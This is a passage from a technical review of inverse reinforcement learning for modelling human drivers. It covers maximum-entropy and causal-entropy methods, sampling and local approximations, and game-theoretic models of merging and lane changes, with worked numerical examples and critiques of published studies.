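(1/Z(w)) Σ f(ξ′) exp(w · f(ξ′)) = Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′)

which is the average of the features under the model's current probabilities. For one recording, the gradient is therefore

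∇L(w) = f(ξ) − Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′)

or observed features minus expected features. If drivers keep further from other cars than the model predicts, the closeness part of the gradient is negative, and a step along the gradient lowers the weight on closeness. The program repeats such steps until the difference is zero, when the model reproduces the drivers' average features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximising the likelihood and maximising entropy under the feature constraints lead to the same gradient. When the driver's actions fully determine the trajectory, L also has no false peaks, so the program can start from any weights.

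Suppose going has a progress of 1.0 and a closeness of 0.8, yielding has a progress of 0.4 and a closeness of 0.1, and the driver yields. With both weights at zero, each option has a probability of 1/2, so the expected progress is 0.7 and the expected closeness is 0.45. The gradient is the observed features minus the expected ones, (0.4 − 0.7, 0.1 − 0.45) = (−0.3, −0.35). After one gradient step of size 1, the weights are −0.3 for progress and −0.35 for closeness. Going now has a reward of −0.58 and yielding has −0.155, so the probability of yielding rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

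The prediction has improved, but the negative weight on progress implies that the driver prefers to arrive later. Going had more progress and more closeness than yielding, so the driver's choice to yield lowers both weights. More recordings of the same gap don't fix this. If drivers yield in 80 of 100 such encounters, any weights that make the reward for going 1.39 points lower than the reward for yielding fit perfectly, and the program, starting from zero, ends at −0.98 for progress and −1.14 for closeness.

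Recordings from a different gap help. Suppose that entering a wider gap has a closeness of only 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged, and that drivers enter it in 70 of 100 encounters. Only one pair of weights then fits both sets of recordings, 2.03 for progress and −3.72 for closeness. It is harder to tell whether varied recordings are always enough to identify the reward.

Drivers who always make the same choice cause another difficulty. If all 100 yield at the narrow gap, the model matches their features only when the probability of yielding is exactly 1, which would take infinite weights. Programs usually keep the weights finite by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the likelihood. The size of this penalty partly determines how decisive the fitted driver appears.

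### When outcomes are random

So far the driver's actions have determined the whole trajectory, but a driver merging from a ramp often cannot be sure whether the main-road car will make room. Suppose yielding always has a reward of 0, while going has a reward of 2 if the other driver makes room and −4 if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected reward of going is −1, so the softmax with β = 1 gives it a probability of 0.27.

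In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues handle random outcomes by multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its outcomes. They offer this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In the merge example, it gives a weight of 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69 to going when the other driver eases off, 0.5 × exp(−4) = 0.01 to going when the other driver does not, and 1 to yielding. The probability of going is therefore 0.79, nearly three times the correct value. The formula also implies that the other driver eases off in more than 99 per cent of encounters where the ramp driver goes, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

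Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the probability into the exponential. Since 0.5 = exp(−0.69), the formula treats the good outcome as something the driver can choose by giving up 0.69 points, but a driver can't secure another driver's cooperation this way. The error comes from maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the other car's movement as well as the ramp driver's own choices. This favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted part of this entropy "bonus entropy".

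The inferred reward is then wrong too. Because the formula overpredicts going, fitting it to drivers who go 27 per cent of the time makes the inferred value of going too low. If a researcher knew the values of 0 and −4 and only had to infer the value of going when the other driver eases off, the estimate would be negative, although the true value is 2.

Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the driver's own actions, given the situation at the time:

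H = E[−Σ γᵗ log P(aₜ | sₜ)]

The sum runs over the time steps t. Maximising this quantity under the same feature constraints gives a softmax over actions. Q follows the same recursive equation, with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). Q now includes the average over outcomes, so the program averages before it applies the exponential. Going therefore has the correct value of −1 and the correct probability of 0.27. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. These are also the equations of Rust's random-utility model with β = 1, and Rawat and Rust describe how economics and machine learning arrived at them separately. When each action has only one possible outcome, causal entropy and trajectory entropy give the same answer. Causal entropy is still a standard principle, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses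 it to choose among policies that match the observed features equally well.

The logarithm in V matters even without randomness. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. If V were the value of the best continuation, a driver would take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With the logarithm of the sum, the driver takes each route a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues regard equal shares as correct. But if the two routes that start together differ only in their last few metres, they are near-copies, and by Debreu's objection to the softmax, a half for the separate route and a quarter for each of the others would be the better split.

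### The sum over all trajectories

The expected features depend on the probability of every possible trajectory. Five seconds of driving in 0.1-second steps involves 50 decisions. With only nine combinations of steering and acceleration at each step, there are 9⁵⁰ trajectories, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

The recursion for V avoids listing every trajectory because it needs only one value for each situation. Ziebart and colleagues used such a recursion to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS records. Their road network was large but finite, with more than 300,000 segments, and they saved further time by considering only reasonably good routes. The most likely route under the learned weights shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route.

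A merge is harder because positions and speeds vary continuously. Describing two cars takes eight numbers, since each car has a position along the road, a position across it, a speed and a heading. A grid with 20 values for each number has 25.6 billion cells, and the program has to recalculate V on the whole grid every time the weights change. Driving researchers have mostly used either a local approximation of the reward or a sample of trajectories instead.

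### A local approximation

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the total reward near a recorded trajectory with a quadratic function. The exponential of a quadratic with a peak is a bell curve, whose integral has an exact formula. The log probability of the recording becomes

log P ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

where g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the driver's actions, H is the matrix of its curvatures, and d is the number of action values in the trajectory. The term with g is zero if the recording is exactly at a peak of the reward and negative if it is off to one side. The term with det(−H) is larger when the peak is sharper. The best weights therefore put a sharp peak close to what the driver did.

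Suppose a driver's reward for choosing an acceleration u is pu − cu²/2, where p is the weight on progress and c the weight on discomfort. The driver accelerates at 0.5 m/s² on one occasion and 1.5 m/s² on another. The likelihood of these two choices is highest at p = c = 4, where the predicted accelerations follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the two accelerations had been closer together around the same average, both weights would have been larger.

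Levine and Koltun's method only requires each recording to be better than small variations on it. It can therefore learn from a driver who, in their example, takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. In their tests on a simple navigation task, the original maximum-entropy method did not converge to the right behaviour from examples of this kind, however many it was given.

The same property is a disadvantage at a merge, where going and yielding are separate peaks. When the recorded driver yields, the approximation compares slightly earlier and later braking but leaves out every trajectory in which the driver goes. Researchers can therefore learn how a driver prefers to yield, but much less about what made yielding better than going. The method also needs features that change smoothly, which rules out a simple yes-or-no feature for a collision, and it assumes outcomes are not random.

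Levine and Koltun tested a version with a more flexible reward function on people driving in a simulator, using sixteen 13-second examples of aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. They compared paths generated from the learned rewards with human driving that they had held back. For the aggressive style, the average speeds were almost identical, at 158.1 and 158.2 km/h. For tailgating, the learned reward produced an average of 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3 km/h for the human driving. Levine and Koltun described the results as similar, which slightly overstates the match for tailgating.

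### Sampling candidate trajectories

The other approach replaces the sum over all trajectories with a sum over a manageable number of candidates, M:

Z(w) ≈ Σ exp(w · f(ξₘ)), for m = 1 to M

The candidates can include both going and yielding, and the features need not be smooth. However, uneven sampling distorts learning as well as predictions. Suppose the program samples three trajectories for going and one for yielding, with the features used earlier. At zero weights, the expected features are now 0.85 and 0.625, and the gradient is (−0.45, −0.525) instead of (−0.3, −0.35). The sampler therefore changes the learned weights even though the driver's behaviour is the same. If the sampler's probabilities are known, importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each candidate's exponential weight by its probability of being sampled.

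In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) generate candidate trajectories by finding collision-free paths, smoothing them into curves that a car can follow, and adding speed profiles to each path. Where two cars meet, the method generates separate speed profiles for passing first and for yielding. To reduce the effect of uneven sampling, which Bobu and colleagues had pointed out, it divides the range of feature values into bins and resamples so that each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates.

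Wu and colleagues applied their method to drone recordings of American roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset, with 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another. They fixed β at 1 and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers in each group, so the result is an average driver's reward. They report better predictions than with Levine and Koltun's method. They also criticise that method because calculating the curvatures takes a long time for long trajectories.

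*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) learns reward weights from human driving by using the candidate trajectories that an automated car's planner already generates. The planner, developed at Volkswagen, searches thousands of combinations of acceleration and steering and discards low-value ones as it goes. Weights learned from human driving in a test vehicle reproduced that driving better than weights that experts had tuned by hand. However, the researchers recorded only static surroundings and switched off the detection of other road users. Which candidates the planner discards also depends on the current weights, so it may drop some that would have mattered under better weights.

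### Rewards for individual highway drivers

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted a separate reward function to each of 100 drivers. They used the NGSIM dataset, which covers nearly 3,000 vehicles over 15 minutes on a 640-metre section of US Highway 101. They chose 50 vehicles that changed lanes and 50 that did not. They cut each vehicle's recording into 50 clips of 5 seconds, used 35 to fit the reward weights and kept 15 for testing.

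For each clip, the program generates about 30 smooth candidates. A candidate ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at a speed between 5 m/s below and 5 m/s above the initial speed. The reward has eight features:

| Concern | Features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Speed |
| Comfort | Forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, and jerk (the rate at which forward acceleration changes) |
| Risk | Closeness in time to the car ahead, closeness in time to the car behind, and collision |
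| Effect on others | Total braking that the driver's movement forces on other cars |

Closeness in time is exp(−h), where h is the number of seconds the following car would need to close the gap at its current speed. The program learns seven of the weights, but Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave better accuracy. This weight may be hard to learn because its gradient includes observed minus expected collisions. If the recordings contain no collisions and some candidates do, that term is always negative, and only the penalty for large weights stops the collision weight from falling without limit.

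The other cars follow their recorded paths unless the candidate would leave too small a gap in front of them. In that case, they brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car. The driver's reward therefore accounts for how others react, but those reactions follow a rule rather than the other drivers' own rewards.

Huang and colleagues measure accuracy with an error they call human likeness. It is the distance between the driver's true position after 5 seconds and the closest of the final positions of the three most probable candidates. On the test clips, this error averaged 2.07 metres with individual rewards and 2.68 metres with one reward shared by all drivers. It averaged 4.50 metres for the Intelligent Driver Model combined with a rule for lane changes, and 4.99 metres for a prediction of constant velocity.

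These comparisons favour the individual rewards in two ways. The learned rewards were scored on the best of three predictions, whereas the simpler models made only one. The training and test clips also share much of the same driving. Each vehicle was on the road section for only 50 to 70 seconds, so its 50 five-second clips must overlap heavily, and they were split at random. The shared reward was learned from clips of only 20 vehicles, so it lacked this advantage for most of the 100 drivers. The difference between drivers may be real, but the 0.61-metre improvement probably overstates it.

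Huang and colleagues then removed each of the two parts of the model that deal with interaction. The table gives the average error in metres on the test clips.

| Version | Individual rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Without the feature for braking forced on others | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Other cars keep to their recorded paths | 2.15 | 3.17 |

Both changes made predictions worse, especially with the shared reward. Keeping the other cars on their recorded paths slightly reduced the error on the training clips, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres with individual rewards, but increased the test error. Huang and colleagues suggest that a biased sum over candidates causes this. If a driver could have changed lanes because the car behind would have slowed down, the lane change ends in a crash in a simulation where that car never slows. The candidate then has almost no weight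 in the sum, so the program learns from a comparison that leaves out a real option.

The full model also uses the recorded future of the surrounding cars, which a real driver does not have. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a forecast during testing, the error rose to 2.32 metres with individual rewards and 2.72 metres with the shared one, which reduced the advantage of individual rewards over the shared one by about a third. They caution that their rewards only rank this particular set of candidates and may not work as a general reward for training an automated driver.

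### Neural rewards

The likelihood stays the same when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. The gradient still compares recorded driving with driving expected under the model, but it uses the derivative of the reward with respect to each network parameter instead of the features. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) tests both kinds of reward on driving tasks. It generates trajectories by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly adjusts a trajectory in the direction that raises its reward and adds a little random noise each time. Huang and colleagues preferred a weighted sum because its weights are easier to interpret, but suggested neural rewards for future work.

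Random outcomes are still a problem for neural methods. Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning, which uses importance sampling, and adversarial IRL, which trains a second network to distinguish recorded behaviour from generated behaviour. Guided cost learning relies on trajectory entropy and is only well founded when outcomes are predictable. Many of the key theoretical results for adversarial IRL also require predictable outcomes.

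Learning a reward now takes less computation than it used to. In an August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust cite new estimators by Oğuz and Bray that allow rewards represented by neural networks and avoid solving the full decision problem again at every step, with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. That reward covers the choice of roads in a finite network, not the continuous movements by which two drivers settle who goes first.

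## How are rewards recovered when drivers react to each other?

A main-road driver who brakes because a ramp driver pushes in can appear to prefer driving slowly. In the merge game, going is worth 3 − 7q points more than yielding, where q is the probability that the other driver goes. Suppose ramp drivers push in 63 per cent of the time and main-road drivers know it. With β = 1, main-road drivers then yield in 80 per cent of encounters. A researcher who assigns one fixed value to going and one to yielding would conclude that they prefer yielding by 1.4 points. On a road where ramp drivers always wait, that model would still predict yielding 80 per cent of the time, although these drivers would yield only 5 per cent of the time.

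Taking the other car's recorded movement into account corrects this mistake but can introduce another. Suppose the main-road driver chooses first and makes room, although the ramp driver would almost certainly have waited. The main-road driver gives up 1.94 points by making room, which suggests some consideration for others. But in the recording, the ramp car pulls in. If the model replays that movement as fixed, going is worth −4 and yielding 0, so yielding looks like simple self-protection. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, object that methods which fit each driver to the other's recorded trajectory do not account for real interaction.

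The remedies differ in how much reasoning about each other they attribute to the drivers.

### Separating the decision from the trajectory

Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a merge as two linked choices. The driver decides whether to go ahead of the other car or behind it, then chooses a trajectory that carries out the decision. The probability of a trajectory ξ is

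P(ξ) = Σ P(d) · P(ξ | d)

where the sum runs over the decisions d. Both probabilities also depend on the other car's future trajectory, which the model takes as known.

The program first fits rewards to the trajectories, with separate weights for each decision. It uses Levine and Koltun's local approximation, which compares a recording only with small variations on it. This is enough for fitting the trajectories, although it was a drawback for learning why a driver yields. With separate weights, a driver who merges behind can care more about comfort and less about speed than one who merges in front.

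A softmax then gives the probability of each decision from two features: the total reward of the best trajectory under that decision, and the angle through which the line between the two cars turns. Because only the best trajectory counts, adding near-identical trajectories for going doesn't make going more likely. However, the rewards under the two decisions have to be comparable, and the trajectory step can't ensure this. Adding 5 points to the reward of every yielding trajectory wouldn't change how likely each one is given that the driver yields, but it could reverse the predicted decision.

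Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka used 134 ramp merges from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80, with 80 merges for fitting and 54 for testing. They cut the test merges into 2,000 short clips and gave each method four possible motions per clip, one of which was the real motion. The scores are squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
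|---|---|---|---|
| Too little probability on the real motion | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive motions | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangerous motions | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Published total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

The published totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows, but the ranking is the same either way. Hierarchical IRL has the best total but was the worst at recognising what the driver actually did. Its error of 0.112 is the same as if it had always given the real motion a probability of 0.67. The equivalent probability for the neural network is 0.76. Hierarchical IRL has the best total because it did better in the rows on aggressive and dangerous motions, where the score weights mistakes by their consequences. On 20 longer test trajectories, its predicted path was on average 0.62 metres from the real one, but there is no matching figure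 for the other methods.

An automated car can give the model its own plan as the future trajectory that the human driver reacts to. When the merging driver and the main-road driver are both human, the model explains each driver's choice by what the other goes on to do. The model can learn that a driver brakes because another car is coming in, but not that the driver let it in.

### Putting a price on inconvenience

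A driver who makes room may simply care about the other person. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add this concern to the reward as a courtesy term. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards the formula is

R = R_self − λ · max(0, R*_other − R_other)

Here R_other is the other driver's reward, R*_other is the best reward that driver could have had in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The driver loses reward for making the other worse off than in the alternative, but gains none for making the other better off. This asymmetry reflects the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

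In the earlier example, where the main-road driver chooses first, we can assume the ramp driver would get 2 points on an empty road. On average, the ramp driver gets 2.07 points less than this if the main-road driver goes, but only 0.14 less if the main-road driver yields. At λ = 1, going and yielding are therefore worth almost exactly the same to the main-road driver, and at λ = 1.7 the main-road driver yields in about 80 per cent of encounters.

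How a courteous car behaves depends on the alternative situation used for comparison. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: a road without the courteous car, a courteous car that does all it can to help, and a courteous car that carries on as before. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right as an automated car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the automated car carries on, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car goes first. Under either of the other alternatives, it slows down. For a lane change in front of someone who wants to hold a steady speed, all three alternatives lead to the same behaviour.

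To test whether people are courteous, Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from the Interstate 80 recordings and fitted rewards with and without the courtesy term to 100 of them. They acknowledge that an extra feature can be expected to improve the fit to the training data, so the other 53 lane changes are a better test. On these, the trajectories produced with the courtesy term were closer to the recorded ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind than those produced without it.

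Adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane set to 1, the weight on keeping to the desired speed fell from 20,800 to 196, while the weight on avoiding jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. The same recordings therefore fit either a driver who cares a great deal about speed or one who cares about smoothness and the driver behind. A poor model of interaction can distort every weight, including those unrelated to other cars.

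Some of this courtesy may be caution. The selfish reward has a safety feature that falls exponentially with the distance to nearby cars, so a car a few lengths behind may barely affect it. A driver who leaves a larger gap for fear of being hit from behind would then appear considerate.

### Counting on the other driver to brake

Someone who cuts in may also be counting on the driver behind to brake. Song set out to learn rewards for this situation from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In each encounter, a car is alongside a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane, and its speed differs by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s from that of the car at the back of the gap. The encounter counts as a cut-in if the car completes a lane change within 3 seconds after these conditions end, and otherwise as a "stay". Cut-ins make up 21.5 per cent of the 586,031 training samples and 294,514 test samples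 combined.

Song compared four IRL models with a game from Wang and colleagues (2022), whose rewards come from physical formulas for acceleration and collision avoidance. The Base model has features for feasibility, safety, comfort and efficiency. The Enhanced model adds yes-or-no features such as "dangerous", the Advanced model adds the recent history of the encounter, and the Hybrid model adds short simulations of what happens next. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

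| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based game | 10 | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Base | 15 | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Enhanced | 23 | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Advanced | 33 | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Hybrid | 36 | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

Song concludes that learning rewards within a game is far better than specifying them from physics, citing precision more than 11 times as high. However, the first three IRL models hardly use the game, because the value of cutting in doesn't depend on the response of the driver behind. They reduce to an ordinary logit choice between two options, in which the weights in the other driver's reward have no effect. In the Enhanced model, the driver behind responds strategically, but this can't be why its precision is higher than the Base model's.

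If the test set has the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, always predicting "stay" would be right 78.5 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models. Song acknowledges this and explains that the models were tuned to detect cut-ins, which are rarer and more dangerous. Their precision is higher than the 21.5 per cent expected from random guessing. But Song set each model's decision threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always predicting a cut-in would score 0.35. The Advanced model scores 0.45 and the Base model 0.39, while the Enhanced model, which has the highest precision, scores only 0.33.

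The physics-based game's published precision of 4.4 per cent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Song reports that the game recognised 39.0 per cent of cut-ins and 74.3 per cent of stays. In 1,000 samples with the stated mix, it would correctly predict 84 of 215 cut-ins and wrongly predict a cut-in for 202 of 785 stays, giving a precision of 84 out of 286, or 29 per cent. A precision of 4.4 per cent would require cut-ins to make up only about 3 per cent of the test set. The same calculation gives the Hybrid model 38 per cent instead of 5.3, but comes within three points of the published precision for the other three models. If 29 per cent is right, the Enhanced model's precision is less than twice that of the physics-based game.

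The learned rewards are no more reliable as a guide to what drivers want. Song limited each weight to between −2 and 2, and three of the weights quoted for the Base model are exactly 2, so the limit determined their size. The fitting procedure also counted cut-ins more heavily because they were rare. Counting each cut-in three times, which is within the range Song tried, would by itself make the model predict a 43 per cent chance of cutting in when the true chance is 20 per cent. This would add 1.1 points to the fitted reward for cutting in, regardless of what drivers want.

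### Inferring how deeply each driver reasons

Tian and colleagues don't assign roles in advance. They infer each driver's depth of reasoning together with both drivers' rewards, using level-k reasoning with softmax responses. Their level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats the other car as a stationary object. For each level k, the program calculates how a driver with the current reward weights would act, then updates the probability of that level after every recorded action:

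P(k | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | k) · P(k | earlier actions)

All levels start out equally likely. The program averages the log-likelihood over the levels using these probabilities, adjusts the reward weights along the gradient, and repeats.

In the merge game, if level 0 always goes, a level-1 driver goes with probability 0.02 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.95, although their rewards are identical. Suppose a driver who is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2 yields. The probability of level 1 then rises to 0.95, and the program can attribute the yielding to what the driver expected the other driver to do, without concluding that the driver cares little about progress. The drawback is that either depth of reasoning or reward can now explain the same choice.

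Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset and tested it on 15 others. They compared it with a model that puts everyone at level 1 and with one that assigns a leader and a follower in advance. The reward's three features were progress, comfort and safety.

| Assumption | Correct yield decisions | Average distance from the real trajectories |
|---|---|---|
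| Inferred depth | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Assigned leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The differences are large, but there were only 15 test merges, so 93 against 73 per cent could be 14 correct merges against 11. The models' mistakes are more informative. In one test merge, both drivers accelerated, then the merging driver eased off slightly. After the main-road driver slowed down, the merging driver accelerated into the gap. The inferred-depth model reproduced this sequence. When both drivers were modelled at level 1, both held back, and the merging driver went only because the lane was ending. In the leader-follower model, each driver tried to accommodate the other's recorded movement, and the merging driver wrongly yielded.

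The assumptions also changed the inferred preferences. When the model inferred the drivers' depth of reasoning, the main-road driver cared mainly about progress and comfort, which is plausible for someone with right of way. When it assumed that everyone reasoned at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. The leader-follower model was fitted 15 times to the same recordings, from random starting weights. In some fits the main-road driver valued safety, and in others progress.

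The method assumes that a driver's depth stays constant during a merge. Tian and colleagues doubt this, because drivers in the recordings seemed to compete briefly for an advantage at the start. The calculation also uses a grid of 250,000 situations for two cars, so adding more cars would be difficult.

### Drivers who signal and probe

Even in these models, drivers move only to get somewhere or to avoid something. A real driver may also edge towards the lane line to show an intention, or slow down to see whether the other driver makes room. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, add rewards for both. Their lane changer reasons at level 2 and assumes that the driver in the next lane reasons at level 1 and infers the lane changer's intentions from its movements. They fix β at 1 so that the reward weights can be identified.

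The reward for showing an intention, which they call pride, depends on how far a movement shifts the other driver's beliefs. Suppose the other driver initially gives even odds that the lane changer urgently needs to move over, and 90 per cent after seeing the car edge across. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the change from one set of probabilities to another, is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

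The reward for probing, called inquiry, measures how much the lane changer can expect to learn from the other driver's response. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be accommodating or stubborn. If an accommodating driver would ease off 90 per cent of the time and a stubborn one 10 per cent, the expected information is also 0.37. It is zero if both would ease off equally often. Factors for safety and the incentive to change lanes then scale these rewards, and each driver has their own weights for pride, inquiry, self-interest and consideration for others.

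In one NGSIM encounter, the driver slowed down before changing lanes. The model without communication predicted that the driver would stay in lane and accelerate. The full model predicted the slowdown because the inquiry reward for it was 1.78 instead of 0.91, which outweighed a small loss in self-interest. A single-driver model might have explained the same slowdown as a preference for low speed. But the driver may also have been lining up with a gap, which the recording can't rule out.

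Li and colleagues fitted 24 mandatory lane changes and 16 discretionary ones. The table shows test errors in metres after 3 seconds, using the best of three predictions.

| Version | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Without communication | 1.715 | 1.146 |
| Full model | 1.463 | 1.068 |
| Without pride | 1.589 | 1.057 |
| Without inquiry | 1.574 | 1.123 |

Adding communication to the model reduced the test error for mandatory lane changes by 14.7 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent in training. The improvement was smaller for discretionary lane changes, where removing pride from the model slightly reduced the error. Li and colleagues interpret these results as good generalisation, but their three-second training and test scenes overlap heavily, like the highway clips that Huang, Wu and Lv used. Extra personal weights could therefore lower the test error without capturing anything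 about communication.

The average fitted weight on pride was negative for both kinds of lane change, which would mean that drivers tend to avoid making their intentions clear. The average weight on inquiry was close to zero but varied more between drivers. As a check, Li and colleagues put ten people in pairs of linked driving simulators and asked how clearly they had expressed their intentions. The participants' answers rose with the calculated pride only in encounters where pride was low (p = 0.07). The corresponding relationship for understanding the other driver was weak (R² = 0.12, p = 0.08).

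### Fitting both drivers to an equilibrium

The strongest assumption is that both drivers anticipate each other correctly. Solving an inverse dynamic game means finding rewards for all drivers at once whose equilibrium matches the recorded trajectories. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) notes that even with two drivers, this requires solving a game for each set of candidate rewards rather than two separate single-driver problems. Because recordings are noisy and incomplete, *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) estimates the cars' true positions and controls along with the rewards. It illustrates the problem with five cars on a highway.

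Some of these methods assume that each driver commits to a whole path at the start. Others use a feedback equilibrium, in which drivers respond to the current situation at every moment, as they do more often in real merging. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) extends the feedback approach to incomplete recordings, and *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) combines it with a neural version of maximum-entropy IRL. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that its estimates are unbiased if the observed trajectories solve the game exactly, but human drivers' trajectories seldom do.

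Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted an equilibrium model to real merges, using 1,738 recorded sequences from highD and the related exiD dataset, 188 of them for testing. Unlike in Song's first three models, each driver's reward depends on both drivers' actions. They fitted reward weights separately at each moment of a merge, then trained the program to predict the weights from the cars' distances and speeds. The model's choice between yielding and not yielding matched the human label at 81.7 per cent of the test points.

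However, the labels are based on acceleration, so any driver who slows down counts as yielding to the merging car, even one who brakes for a bend or a slow car ahead. Weights that change from moment to moment are also hard to interpret as a driver's preferences.

The type of equilibrium also affects what can be learned from the recordings. Huang, Liu and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium, in which drivers may randomise. When they do, each driver's probabilities leave the other driver indifferent, so they depend on the other driver's rewards. If the main-road driver in the merge game got 3 points instead of 2 for going first, the ramp driver's probability of going in the randomised equilibrium would rise from 3/7 to 1/2, while the main-road driver's would stay at 3/7, so the main-road driver's stronger preference would show up only in the ramp driver's behaviour. In a quantal response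 equilibrium, drivers' own rewards also affect their choices directly.

Rewards are also harder to recover when there are several equilibria. With identical rewards and β = 1, the main-road driver may go 94 per cent of the time and the ramp driver 3 per cent, only because both expect it. A researcher who assumed the symmetric equilibrium would mistake this convention for a difference in preferences. Researchers can avoid choosing an equilibrium by using the recorded frequencies as the drivers' expectations. If the main-road driver expects the ramp driver to go 3 per cent of the time (q = 0.03), going is worth 2.8 points more than yielding, which correctly predicts that the main-road driver goes 94 per cent of the time.

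This works only if all the encounters follow the same convention. If the main-road driver usually goes first in half of them and the ramp driver usually goes first in the other half, each goes in about 48.5 per cent of the pooled encounters. The researcher's estimate of the advantage of going would then be about a third of a point too high, because the pooled frequency is not what any of the drivers expected.

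## What does the rationality parameter represent?

Several of the reward-learning studies fixed β at 1 and left everything else to the reward weights. This does no harm while the situation stays the same, but a prediction for a new situation depends on what β stands for. A ramp driver with β = 1 takes an option that is one point worse 27 per cent of the time. Another second to think might lower that figure, or a better camera might show that the driver had a good reason. Researchers have given β four different meanings:

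| What β measures | Why a driver takes the option that looks worse | What should raise β |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's accuracy | The driver misjudges or slips | Practice and attention |
| The spread of hidden motives | The driver has reasons that the recording lacks | Fuller recordings, or a separate fit for each driver |
| The price of thinking | Finding the better option costs more than it gains | More time to decide |
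| The observer's confidence | The model is wrong about what the driver wants | A better model, or a situation that suits it |

### Mistakes or hidden motives

Lian and colleagues describe β as inversely related to the driver's level of error. On this view, β is a property of the driver, like skill.

In practice, researchers often use β to represent more than error. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, simulate traffic in which all the drivers play a quantal response equilibrium. They attribute the randomness to perceptual noise, cognitive limits and varying attitudes to risk, but an attitude to risk is a preference. They also suggest a high β for cautious drivers, a medium one for aggressive drivers and a low one for distracted drivers. Distraction causes errors, so β can represent it, but the reward describes caution and aggression better. An aggressive driver who reliably takes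 small gaps, for example, has a high β and a reward that puts little weight on safety.

Drivers' mistakes can also be systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns people who compare the outputs of a language model, points out that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. A driver who always underestimates the speed of approaching cars will go too often when merging, and no value of β describes that bias. The paper proposes varying β between observations so that choices likely to reflect a bias have less influence on the learned reward.

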